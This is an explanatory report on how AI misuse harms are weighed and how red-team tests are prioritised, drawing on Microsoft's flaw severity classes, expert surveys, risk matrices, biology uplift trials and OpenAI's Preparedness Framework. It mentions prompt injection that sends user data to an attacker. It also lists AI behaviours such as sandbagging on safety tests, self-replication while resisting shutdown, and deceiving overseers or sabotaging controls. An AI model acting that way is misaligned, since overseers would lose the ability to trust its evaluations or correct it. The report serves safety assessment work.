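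Anthropic publishes no formula for combining the factors, so two reviewers can both follow the framework and rank the same harms differently. Suppose a companion chatbot leaves 1,000 users more isolated for years, and a shopping agent overcharges 50,000 users by $20 each. A reviewer who gives most weight to duration will rank the chatbot first, and one who gives most weight to scale will rank the shopping agent first. An outsider could not use the framework to check either ranking.

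The framework is more useful for finding harms than for ranking them. When Anthropic developed a feature that lets its model operate a computer, it considered which kinds of software the model might use. The model could be used for fraud on banking platforms, and for phishing and targeted influence through messaging tools. The company responded with stricter enforcement thresholds and a new monitoring method that summarises activity in stages to protect users' privacy.

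*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when an organisation uses it to compare very different risks. It also notes that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate clearly. Anthropic's approach avoids this false precision but leaves the weighting to whoever does the review.

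### Microsoft's classes for flaws in AI systems

Microsoft does publish rules that lead to a definite answer, but for a narrower problem. Its security centre uses four severity classes to sort the flaws that people report in its AI systems. An example of each is:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | Hidden instructions make an assistant send another user's data to an attacker, without the user doing anything |
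| Important | The same attack works only if the user clicks on something |
| Moderate | An attacker can work out whether a particular confidential record was in the model's training data |
| Low | An attacker can do the same, but only for general or public records |

Microsoft's severity classes depend mainly on what the attacker gains, how confidential the data is and whether the victim has to do anything, such as click. Requiring a click makes the theft of a bank statement less likely, because some users will not click, but it doesn't change how much harm the theft does. The classes therefore partly reflect likelihood, which makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But a team that multiplied the class by a separate estimate of likelihood would count the click twice.

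The severity ratings in the published tables do not depend on how many people a flaw affects. The tables also exclude some flaws. Microsoft, for example, does not count extracting a product's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability.

The largest omission is harmful content. Microsoft treats such reports as either in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. To decide whether a case is in scope, it considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. The categories include information about chemical and biological weapons, encouragement of suicide, hate speech and offensive language, but the classification does not rank encouragement of suicide above offensive language. By contrast, Microsoft rates a leak of another user's confidential request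 as "Important".

A team choosing tests could use these classes to help rank attacks on an email assistant, putting those that need no click first. It would need another scale to divide its effort between testing attacks and testing conversations with distressed users.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues used their five-level scale to compare risks across the whole field. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous ratings and reasons. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round.

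The researchers divided AI risks into 24 categories, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. The number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. An expert who put 40 points on substantial, 40 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would produce a score of 3.8 (0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5).

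They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carried on as before. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest scores in the first scenario were:

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
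| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether through misuse, misbehaviour or accident, so it overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

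The mean scores of these five risks are almost identical, so they are little help in ranking them. The chance of catastrophe varies more. It is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, although their mean scores differ by only 0.05. Risks with the same mean score can have very different chances of catastrophe. For example, if experts were certain that a risk would cause substantial harm, it would score 3, and so would a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The scores also combine severity with likelihood, because an expert who thought a harm would probably never occur could put most of the points on "negligible".

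Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without further mitigation. A risk could reach this top level through economic collapse or the loss of democracy as well as through a million deaths, so the figures don't estimate the chance of a million deaths alone. The 18 chances also can't be added together, because the same disaster might belong to several categories.

Assumed mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The chance fell most for risks where it started high, such as dangerous capabilities. That might mean the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce, or only that the figure had more room to fall. The researchers described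 mitigation only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The intervals around these percentages show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. They would be just as narrow if the experts were all wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues found their results consistent with public forecasting sites to within a factor of ten, a margin so wide that estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

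The ranking also gives testers limited direction. Red teams cannot test a model for competitive dynamics, because these depend on how companies and governments behave. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes everything from national weapons programmes to a lone attacker using an ordinary chatbot. Even a team that fully accepted the experts' ranking would still have to compare the harm scenarios within each category.

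### Grids that multiply severity by likelihood

Teams often compare harms using a risk matrix, a grid with levels of severity on one side and likelihood on the other. They place each harm scenario in a cell, and the cell's colour or score gives the scenario's priority. In many versions, the score is the severity rank multiplied by the likelihood rank.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. An invented example for the email assistant shows how. Suppose the team uses three ranks:

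| Rank | Loss per incident | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under 10 |
| 2 | $1,000 to $100,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| 3 | Over $100,000 | Over 1,000 |

Customers pay 12 false invoices a year, at $1,500 each. Attackers also hijack five large payments a year, at $500,000 each.

False invoices: score 2 × 2 = 4, yearly loss 12 × $1,500 = $18,000

Hijacked payments: score 3 × 1 = 3, yearly loss 5 × $500,000 = $2.5 million

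The grid puts the false invoices first, although the hijacked payments cost almost 140 times as much. This happens because the grid multiplies ranks, which show the order of the losses but not how far apart they are. It treats a rank 3 loss as one and a half times as large as a rank 2 loss, when here it can be hundreds of times as large. Adding the ranks would be better, because each step up in rank on either side of the grid represents roughly a hundredfold increase. Both risks would then score 4, which corrects the wrong order but still hides the difference between them.

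Very different risks can also share a cell. If customers paid 900 false invoices a year at $90,000 each, the loss would be $81 million, and the score would still be 4. Cox calls this range compression. He calculates that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge how severe an uncertain outcome is.

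Grids do worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common, and Cox describes them in such cases as "worse than useless". Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, each counts as high above 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A simple two-by-two grid rates a hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 as medium, because only its severity is high. It rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low, because neither is high. But multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.09 for the medium risk and 0.14 for the low one. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low risk, so a team would do better to choose hazards at random than to use the grid.

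This pattern is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations have usually already dealt with hazards that are both frequent and severe. The email assistant in the earlier example fits the pattern, since it misreads 2,000 dates a year but wipes only ten mailboxes.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The grid still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly, although the largest low risk was 1,000 times the smallest. It ranked risks wrongly only when the researchers added invented cases that followed the same pattern as the data. The grid rated two of these cases as medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low.

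The researchers concluded that the problem was real but had limited practical effect in this case, and that people should use grids to inform decisions, not to determine them. The test covered only twelve infections, and the researchers had much better data on frequency than anyone has for most misuse of AI.

Some errors come from careless design. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of grids in petroleum engineering, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. A team can avoid this error by checking the colours against actual values before it uses the grid.

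*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing grids with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions. That would have prevented the error with the invoices. Quantitative assessment is much harder for a harm such as losing control of an AI system, because there are no past cases to count. A precise-looking figure for such a harm could be as misleading as a coloured cell in a grid.

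The main argument for grids is that they make people compare harms. To place a wiped mailbox and a false invoice on the same scale, a team must discuss which is worse, and anyone who disagrees can see where each was placed. Cox accepts that organisations may use grids with caution if they explain the judgements behind them, but notes that little research has checked whether grids improve decisions. The EU's code of practice allows risk estimates to be presented as a grid, including one that uses ranges of probability and financial damage instead of ranks. For the false invoices, a team could write "10 to 15 incidents a year, $1,000 to $2,000 each" beside the score, which would make the mistake easy to see.

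### One catastrophe or a million small losses

Suppose a developer can run only one more round of tests. It could look for ways to misuse its model in an attack that would kill 5,000 people, which it thinks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in the coming year. Or it could look for ways to misuse the model in a scam that will almost certainly cost a million people $100 each.

If a scam takes $100 from each of a million people, each loss is negligible on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, but the total of $100 million is on the border between substantial and severe. The rating depends on whether the team enters each victim separately or the scam as a whole. A grid cannot settle this, because no number of low risks adds up to a medium one under this method. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this as a limitation.

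The developer could also multiply each harm by its probability. The attack then has an expected toll of half a death (5,000 ÷ 10,000), against a loss of $100 million from the scam. Comparing them requires a ratio between money and deaths. At $20 million per death, the ratio in OpenAI's newer definition, the attack counts as a $10 million loss and the scam comes first. The attack would come first only if its chance were above 1 in 1,000. That threshold would be 1 in 5,000 with the older definition's ratio of $100 million, and 1 in 5 with the researchers' ratio of $100,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below these thresholds.

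A team could reasonably give the attack more weight than this arithmetic implies, because a death can't be reversed, while a bank can refund $100. Victims of a scam also complain, so the developer could find and fix the problem after release, but it might not learn of the attack until it happens. On the other hand, the scam is almost certain to happen, and $100 is a week's food for some of its victims. A team that always put the worst imaginable harm first might never test for fraud.

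*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves unresolved whether very different harms can be added together, and whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make a whole system unacceptable. Some developers treat catastrophic risks separately from other harms. Anthropic has a separate policy for them, and OpenAI's high bar for severe harm has a similar effect. Each team then doesn't have to compare a mass killing with a scam. But managers still compare the two when they divide staff between them, for example by assigning twenty testers to catastrophic risks and five to fraud, and they may not record their reasons.

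## How likely misuse is, and how much the AI adds to it

A company can estimate what a hijacked payment would cost by looking at the payments its customers make. Estimating how often thieves will hijack one is harder, because thieves hide what they do and change their methods when something stops working. If the company's email assistant blocks payment demands from unfamiliar addresses, scammers may start taking over familiar ones. The company's records of past fraud would then describe a method scammers no longer use.

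Even well-informed analysts can prepare for the wrong attack. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) recall in *The PPOu Framework* that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to avoid detection.

The worst events also have no past cases from which to estimate their likelihood. If ten years passed without anyone using AI to carry out a mass killing, the yearly chance could still have been as high as 26%, assuming it stayed constant (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at the usual 95% confidence level). In practice the chance would change, because models would gain new capabilities over those ten years.

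### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry sort the evidence on likelihood into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, for example whether a language model can help a foreign government make an unpopular policy look popular by writing to politicians as invented voters. Performance is how well the system does it, and observed use is whether people use it that way in the real world.

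A red team could test plausibility by asking the model for a letter from a worried voter in a particular district. One convincing letter would be enough. Testers can do this quickly and before release, but they have no standard for how close to success a model must come. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin that treats a model that nearly succeeds as able to do the task, since further training or better tools might let it succeed. They also warn that a developer's staff may lack expertise in the harm, or may play down risks if they think the company wants to release the product.

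Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. In a 2023 field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators and counted the replies. Legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. Musser modelled the costs of such a campaign, including how the savings depend on the share of the AI's text that is usable and on the risk of discovery. If staff had to rewrite most of the letters, the AI would save them little.

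These methods also have limits. Getting a reply to a letter does not show that the letter changed anyone's vote, and researchers cannot ethically give a real propaganda agency a new model to see how the agency would use it. Benchmarks cost less to run, but a model may have seen the answers during training.

To study observed use, investigators ask who uses the system, for what and how often. A developer could search its records for an account that writes hundreds of letters supposedly from different voters. Reports of such cases give direct evidence of what attackers choose to do, which testers otherwise have to guess. Testers can also use them to correct their tests. Goldstein and Sastry imagine a case in which testers check whether a model helps with new chemical weapons, while terrorists use it to plan the timing and communications of an attack.

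Developers' reports undercount misuse, partly because developers cannot monitor models that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. They rely on journalists and other outside investigators to find that misuse. A single letter to a politician also looks innocent unless the developer knows how the sender distributes it. Outsiders cannot verify how much misuse a company's monitoring catches.

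If a developer found 40 letter-writing campaigns and its monitoring caught between 10% and 50% of them, the true number would be between 80 and 400. A rise to 60 the next year might mean more misuse or better monitoring. The campaigns it misses are likely to be more careful, so the reports could misrepresent the typical attacker. Goldstein and Sastry note that collecting more cases can even make this bias worse. A report of misuse also doesn't show how much the AI contributed, since the same people might have written their letters without it.

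### Uplift depends on the comparison

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance with the other tools available. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because research communities use it for different questions.

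A demonstration of misuse can look more alarming than it is if it isn't compared with what people could do without the AI. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise did not test whether a search engine would have done as well. A later study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues compared teams planning biological attacks with and without AI, using 15 teams. The teams with AI scored slightly worse (a ratio of 0.94), but the difference was not statistically significant.

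The choice of baseline can make the same result look large or small. Suppose that volunteers use a new email assistant to write 100 false payment demands, and a group of bookkeepers would pay 20 of them. Other volunteers write 100 demands with different tools:

| Baseline | Demands paid at baseline | Demands paid with the new assistant | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 4 | 20 | 5.0 |
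| A search engine today | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| A rival AI model | 18 | 20 | 1.1 |

All three ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with the rival model shows what this release adds for a scammer who can already use that rival. The comparison with the tools of 2021, before the wide release of ChatGPT, shows roughly how much AI has added altogether. A developer that compares each model only with the latest rival can miss a steady rise in usefulness to scammers. If five successive models are each 20% more useful than the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model is about 2.5 times as useful as the starting point (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49).

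Many search engines now include AI-written answers, which makes them a less stable baseline than they seem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to keep these answers from their comparison group, so their baseline was closer to the internet of 2021 than to today's.

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices computer-based problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give, and more skilled users might have gained more.

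A ratio also doesn't show the starting level, since a fourfold rise in success could be from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study, an infinite ratio can occur by chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of 25 would have no successes about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵), and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

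### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work, which is different from answering questions about biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

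The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

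The secondary results were more favourable to AI:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
- The AI group reached success in that task about six days sooner.
- More of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

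Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as each group had.

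The participants may also have used the AI poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone may not have changed the result.

Wrong advice from the models is another possible explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt.

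Among those 29, the success rate was 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had reached that point and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, it suggests that the lack of hands-on skill is a smaller barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

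### Whether uplift trials should be routine

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should make uplift studies a standard part of safety testing. Benchmarks test the model without a user, and red teams often stop once the model produces something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use the output. Companies promise to watch for "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers, but their measurements of it can't be compared. Four of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list give no figure for uplift.

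They propose that each study compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example. The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial rules out an increase that large for the mid-2025 models, but not a doubling. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would attempt the task and how much harm each success would do.

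Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a researcher who helped run it and whose reflections were published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. The same researcher puts the costs of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model at little cost, although models now often become too capable for it within months.

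The more serious objection is that large trials take too long. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The METR researcher therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, and a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

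Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, and running trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a preset threshold. But this requires many comparable trials, and the few that exist used different tasks and measures. High benchmark scores also did not lead to clear success in the laboratory. Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

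Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safer proxy tasks, which may be a poor guide to the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Nobody can complete that check for the most dangerous tasks, since it would mean carrying them out.

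*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, recommends describing how AI changes what people do rather than seeking a yes-or-no statistical answer. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since its step-by-step records showed progress that was not visible in the final success rates. But a developer cannot learn from a description alone whether the success rate has doubled.

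### How the type of attacker changes the estimate

A trial with novices shows little about what an expert could do with the same model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks testers to specify the attacker before they design the test. It describes attackers by six attributes:

- Technical sophistication: how well they can use or modify AI models.
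- Prior domain knowledge: what they already know about, for example, biology or hacking.
- Organisational capacity: whether they work alone, in a group or in a large institution.
- Operational infrastructure: the equipment and facilities they already have.
- Financial capacity: what they can spend, from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- Time horizon: how long they can keep going, from less than a day to over six months.

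Each attribute has four or five levels, some based on past attacks. For instance, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

The project describes two examples of possible misusers who could both be called "moderately capable" but who need different tests. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher who acts alone, has access to a university laboratory and can spend months on a plan but less than $1,000. This person already knows the biology, so a model might help more with planning than with facts, and a suitable test would give planning tasks to people with expertise. The second is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and good technical skills, who want money within a week. They know little about their target, so testers should check whether the model speeds up research on it.

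Many developers' safety policies describe potential attackers imprecisely. Some refer to a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attacker without defining the term, while the AI company Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Two companies can therefore appear to report on the same risk while testing for attackers with very different skills and resources.

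AI can add more harm by slightly helping a prolific attacker than by greatly helping less active ones. Suppose that 200 amateur scammers each send 50 false payment demands a year, and an email assistant raises their success rate from 1% to 4%. Victims then pay 300 more demands. A professional gang sends 100,000 demands a year, and the assistant raises its success rate from 5% to 6%. The assistant multiplies the gang's success rate by only 1.2, compared with 4 for the amateurs, but victims pay 1,000 more of the gang's demands.

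The six attributes describe what attackers can do, not how many there are or how much they want to cause harm, so a profile can make a test more realistic but can't be used to estimate how likely misuse is. Testing the more capable profiles is difficult. The METR researcher notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

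### Turning scenarios into bands of likelihood

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations also have few past disasters to learn from. In probabilistic risk assessment, they divide a possible accident into a sequence of events, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Because they have little history to draw on, they estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%".

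Suppose a company wants to estimate how often criminals will use its email assistant to redirect large payments:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting into a supplier's email account | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a customer then pays the criminal | 1% | 10% |
| Successful thefts a year | 0.01 | 10 |

Each of the three estimates spans a factor of ten, so the result spans a factor of 1,000, from one theft in a century to ten a year. The three are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are unrelated, and each true value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, nine results in ten will lie between about 0.05 and 2 thefts a year. But the errors may well be related, since a criminal who is good at breaking into accounts may also be good at deceiving customers.

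The method has other weaknesses when applied to AI. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that assessors cannot divide a modern AI model in this way, and that a model may fail in ways nobody listed. The bands also depend heavily on expert judgement. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most of the papers were right less than half the time.

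Writing down the steps still shows which evidence would help most. The company could use reports of misuse to narrow its estimate of the number of attempts, a red team to test the break-in, and an uplift trial to measure how much more often customers pay when the assistant writes the message. If the trial showed that the assistant doubled the chance of payment, the company would know the uplift fairly well but not the risk, because doubling adds one theft a century if there would otherwise be one a century, but ten a year if there would otherwise be ten a year.

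The assistant might also increase the number of attempts, because it reduces the effort each one takes. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect, because the researchers choose the task and recruit people to attempt it.

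## How organisations choose which risks to test first

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives the expected loss from a risk, but it doesn't show whether a test would reduce that loss. A test prevents harm only if it finds a problem, somebody acts on the finding and the remedy works. A team with a limited budget can therefore rank its tests by how much loss each is likely to prevent per dollar.

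In this illustrative example, Risk A is a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, and Risk B is an invoice scam that would cost a company's customers $10 million. The developer can test for either one, but is unsure how likely A is:

| | Risk A, low estimate | Risk A, high estimate | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| Loss if it happens | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 million |
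| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Chance that the test averts the loss | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Expected saving | $500,000 | $50 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the test | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Saving per dollar | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |

On the low estimate, A's expected loss is twice B's, but B's test saves 80 times as much per dollar, and A's test would save less than it costs. On the high estimate, A comes first. The order changes when A's yearly likelihood reaches 0.8%. Few teams could tell whether a catastrophe's likelihood is above or below that figure, since the low and high estimates for payment thefts in the previous section differed by a factor of 1,000. The chance that the test works is also a guess. If A's yearly likelihood were 0.1% and its test had a 40% chance of averting the loss, the two tests would save the same amount per dollar.

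The order can also change as the team works. If each repeat of B's test removes 40% of the remaining risk, the second saves 24 dollars for every dollar spent, but the tenth saves only about 40 cents, which is less than A's test saves on the low estimate.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a similar principle of mitigating each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it today. However, large developers mostly use lists of risks and capability thresholds to decide what to test. Staff can apply a list without first agreeing on how likely each risk is, which nobody knows.

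### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the closest attention to three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a risk must meet five criteria to qualify. The table shows how these criteria apply to one risk that qualifies and one that does not. The overall results are OpenAI's, but the reasons in the last two columns are an interpretation.

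| Criterion | What it requires | A novice makes a known biological weapon | A government uses AI to sway an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the AI to severe harm | Yes: the path has five stages, from the idea to the release | Yes: AI could write as thousands of invented voters |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Largely: experts can test how much the model helps at each stage | Doubtful: a message that persuades volunteers may change no votes |
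| Severe | Harm that meets OpenAI's high bar for deaths, injuries or economic damage | Yes | Doubtful: a stolen election has no obvious death toll or price |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021 | Yes, if the novice could not have done it then | Partly: governments already ran such campaigns, at greater cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Yes: nobody can recall a released pathogen | Doubtful: opponents have time to respond, but may not reverse the result |

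In 2025, OpenAI reconsidered the risks of persuasion and concluded that they do not fit the criteria, and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. It still bans people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence campaigns.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so narrowly failing one excludes even a large risk. The criteria do not include likelihood. A risk counts as plausible if there is a path to the harm, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. The criteria therefore identify serious risks but do not rank them.

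OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked category. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Tests that could reveal a Critical capability therefore have to start before the model is finished.

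OpenAI also sets priorities within a category. It tests biological ability ahead of chemical ability because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as an indicator for both. This saves work, but would understate the danger from a model that was better at chemistry than at biology.

The criteria do not determine how many testers each category gets. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for the three tracked areas all report to its head of safety (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). On either account, different people lead different areas, so somebody above them has to decide whether the next tester works on biology or cybersecurity.

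### The research categories

OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It calls them research categories, and works on threat models and better tests for them. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging: behaving so differently in a safety test than in real use that the result is misleading.
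- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards: deceiving overseers or sabotaging the controls on the model.
- Nuclear and radiological: helping someone develop a nuclear or radiological threat without detection.

Some risks matter mainly because they affect tests for other risks. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could score below the High threshold in biology even though its true ability is well above it. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

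OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this list in 2025 for a different reason. It explained that a working weapon requires classified expertise, special equipment and material that is very hard to get, which makes misuse less likely. It also argued that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, though this makes the risk harder to measure without reducing it. The company still tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about building weapons.

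### Watching for manipulation after release

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation. In it, OpenAI prefers to monitor for many of these risks, including influence campaigns, after release rather than test for them beforehand.

The argument for this is that harm depends heavily on how people use the text. Tests on volunteers can show whether a letter to a politician is persuasive, but not whether anyone will send 5,000 copies of it under different names.

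Monitoring, however, can only detect a campaign that has already begun. If OpenAI does not measure persuasion before release, it will not know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one until people are using it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google believes that this kind of harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it avoids very expensive security for such models but still keeps a threshold to test against.

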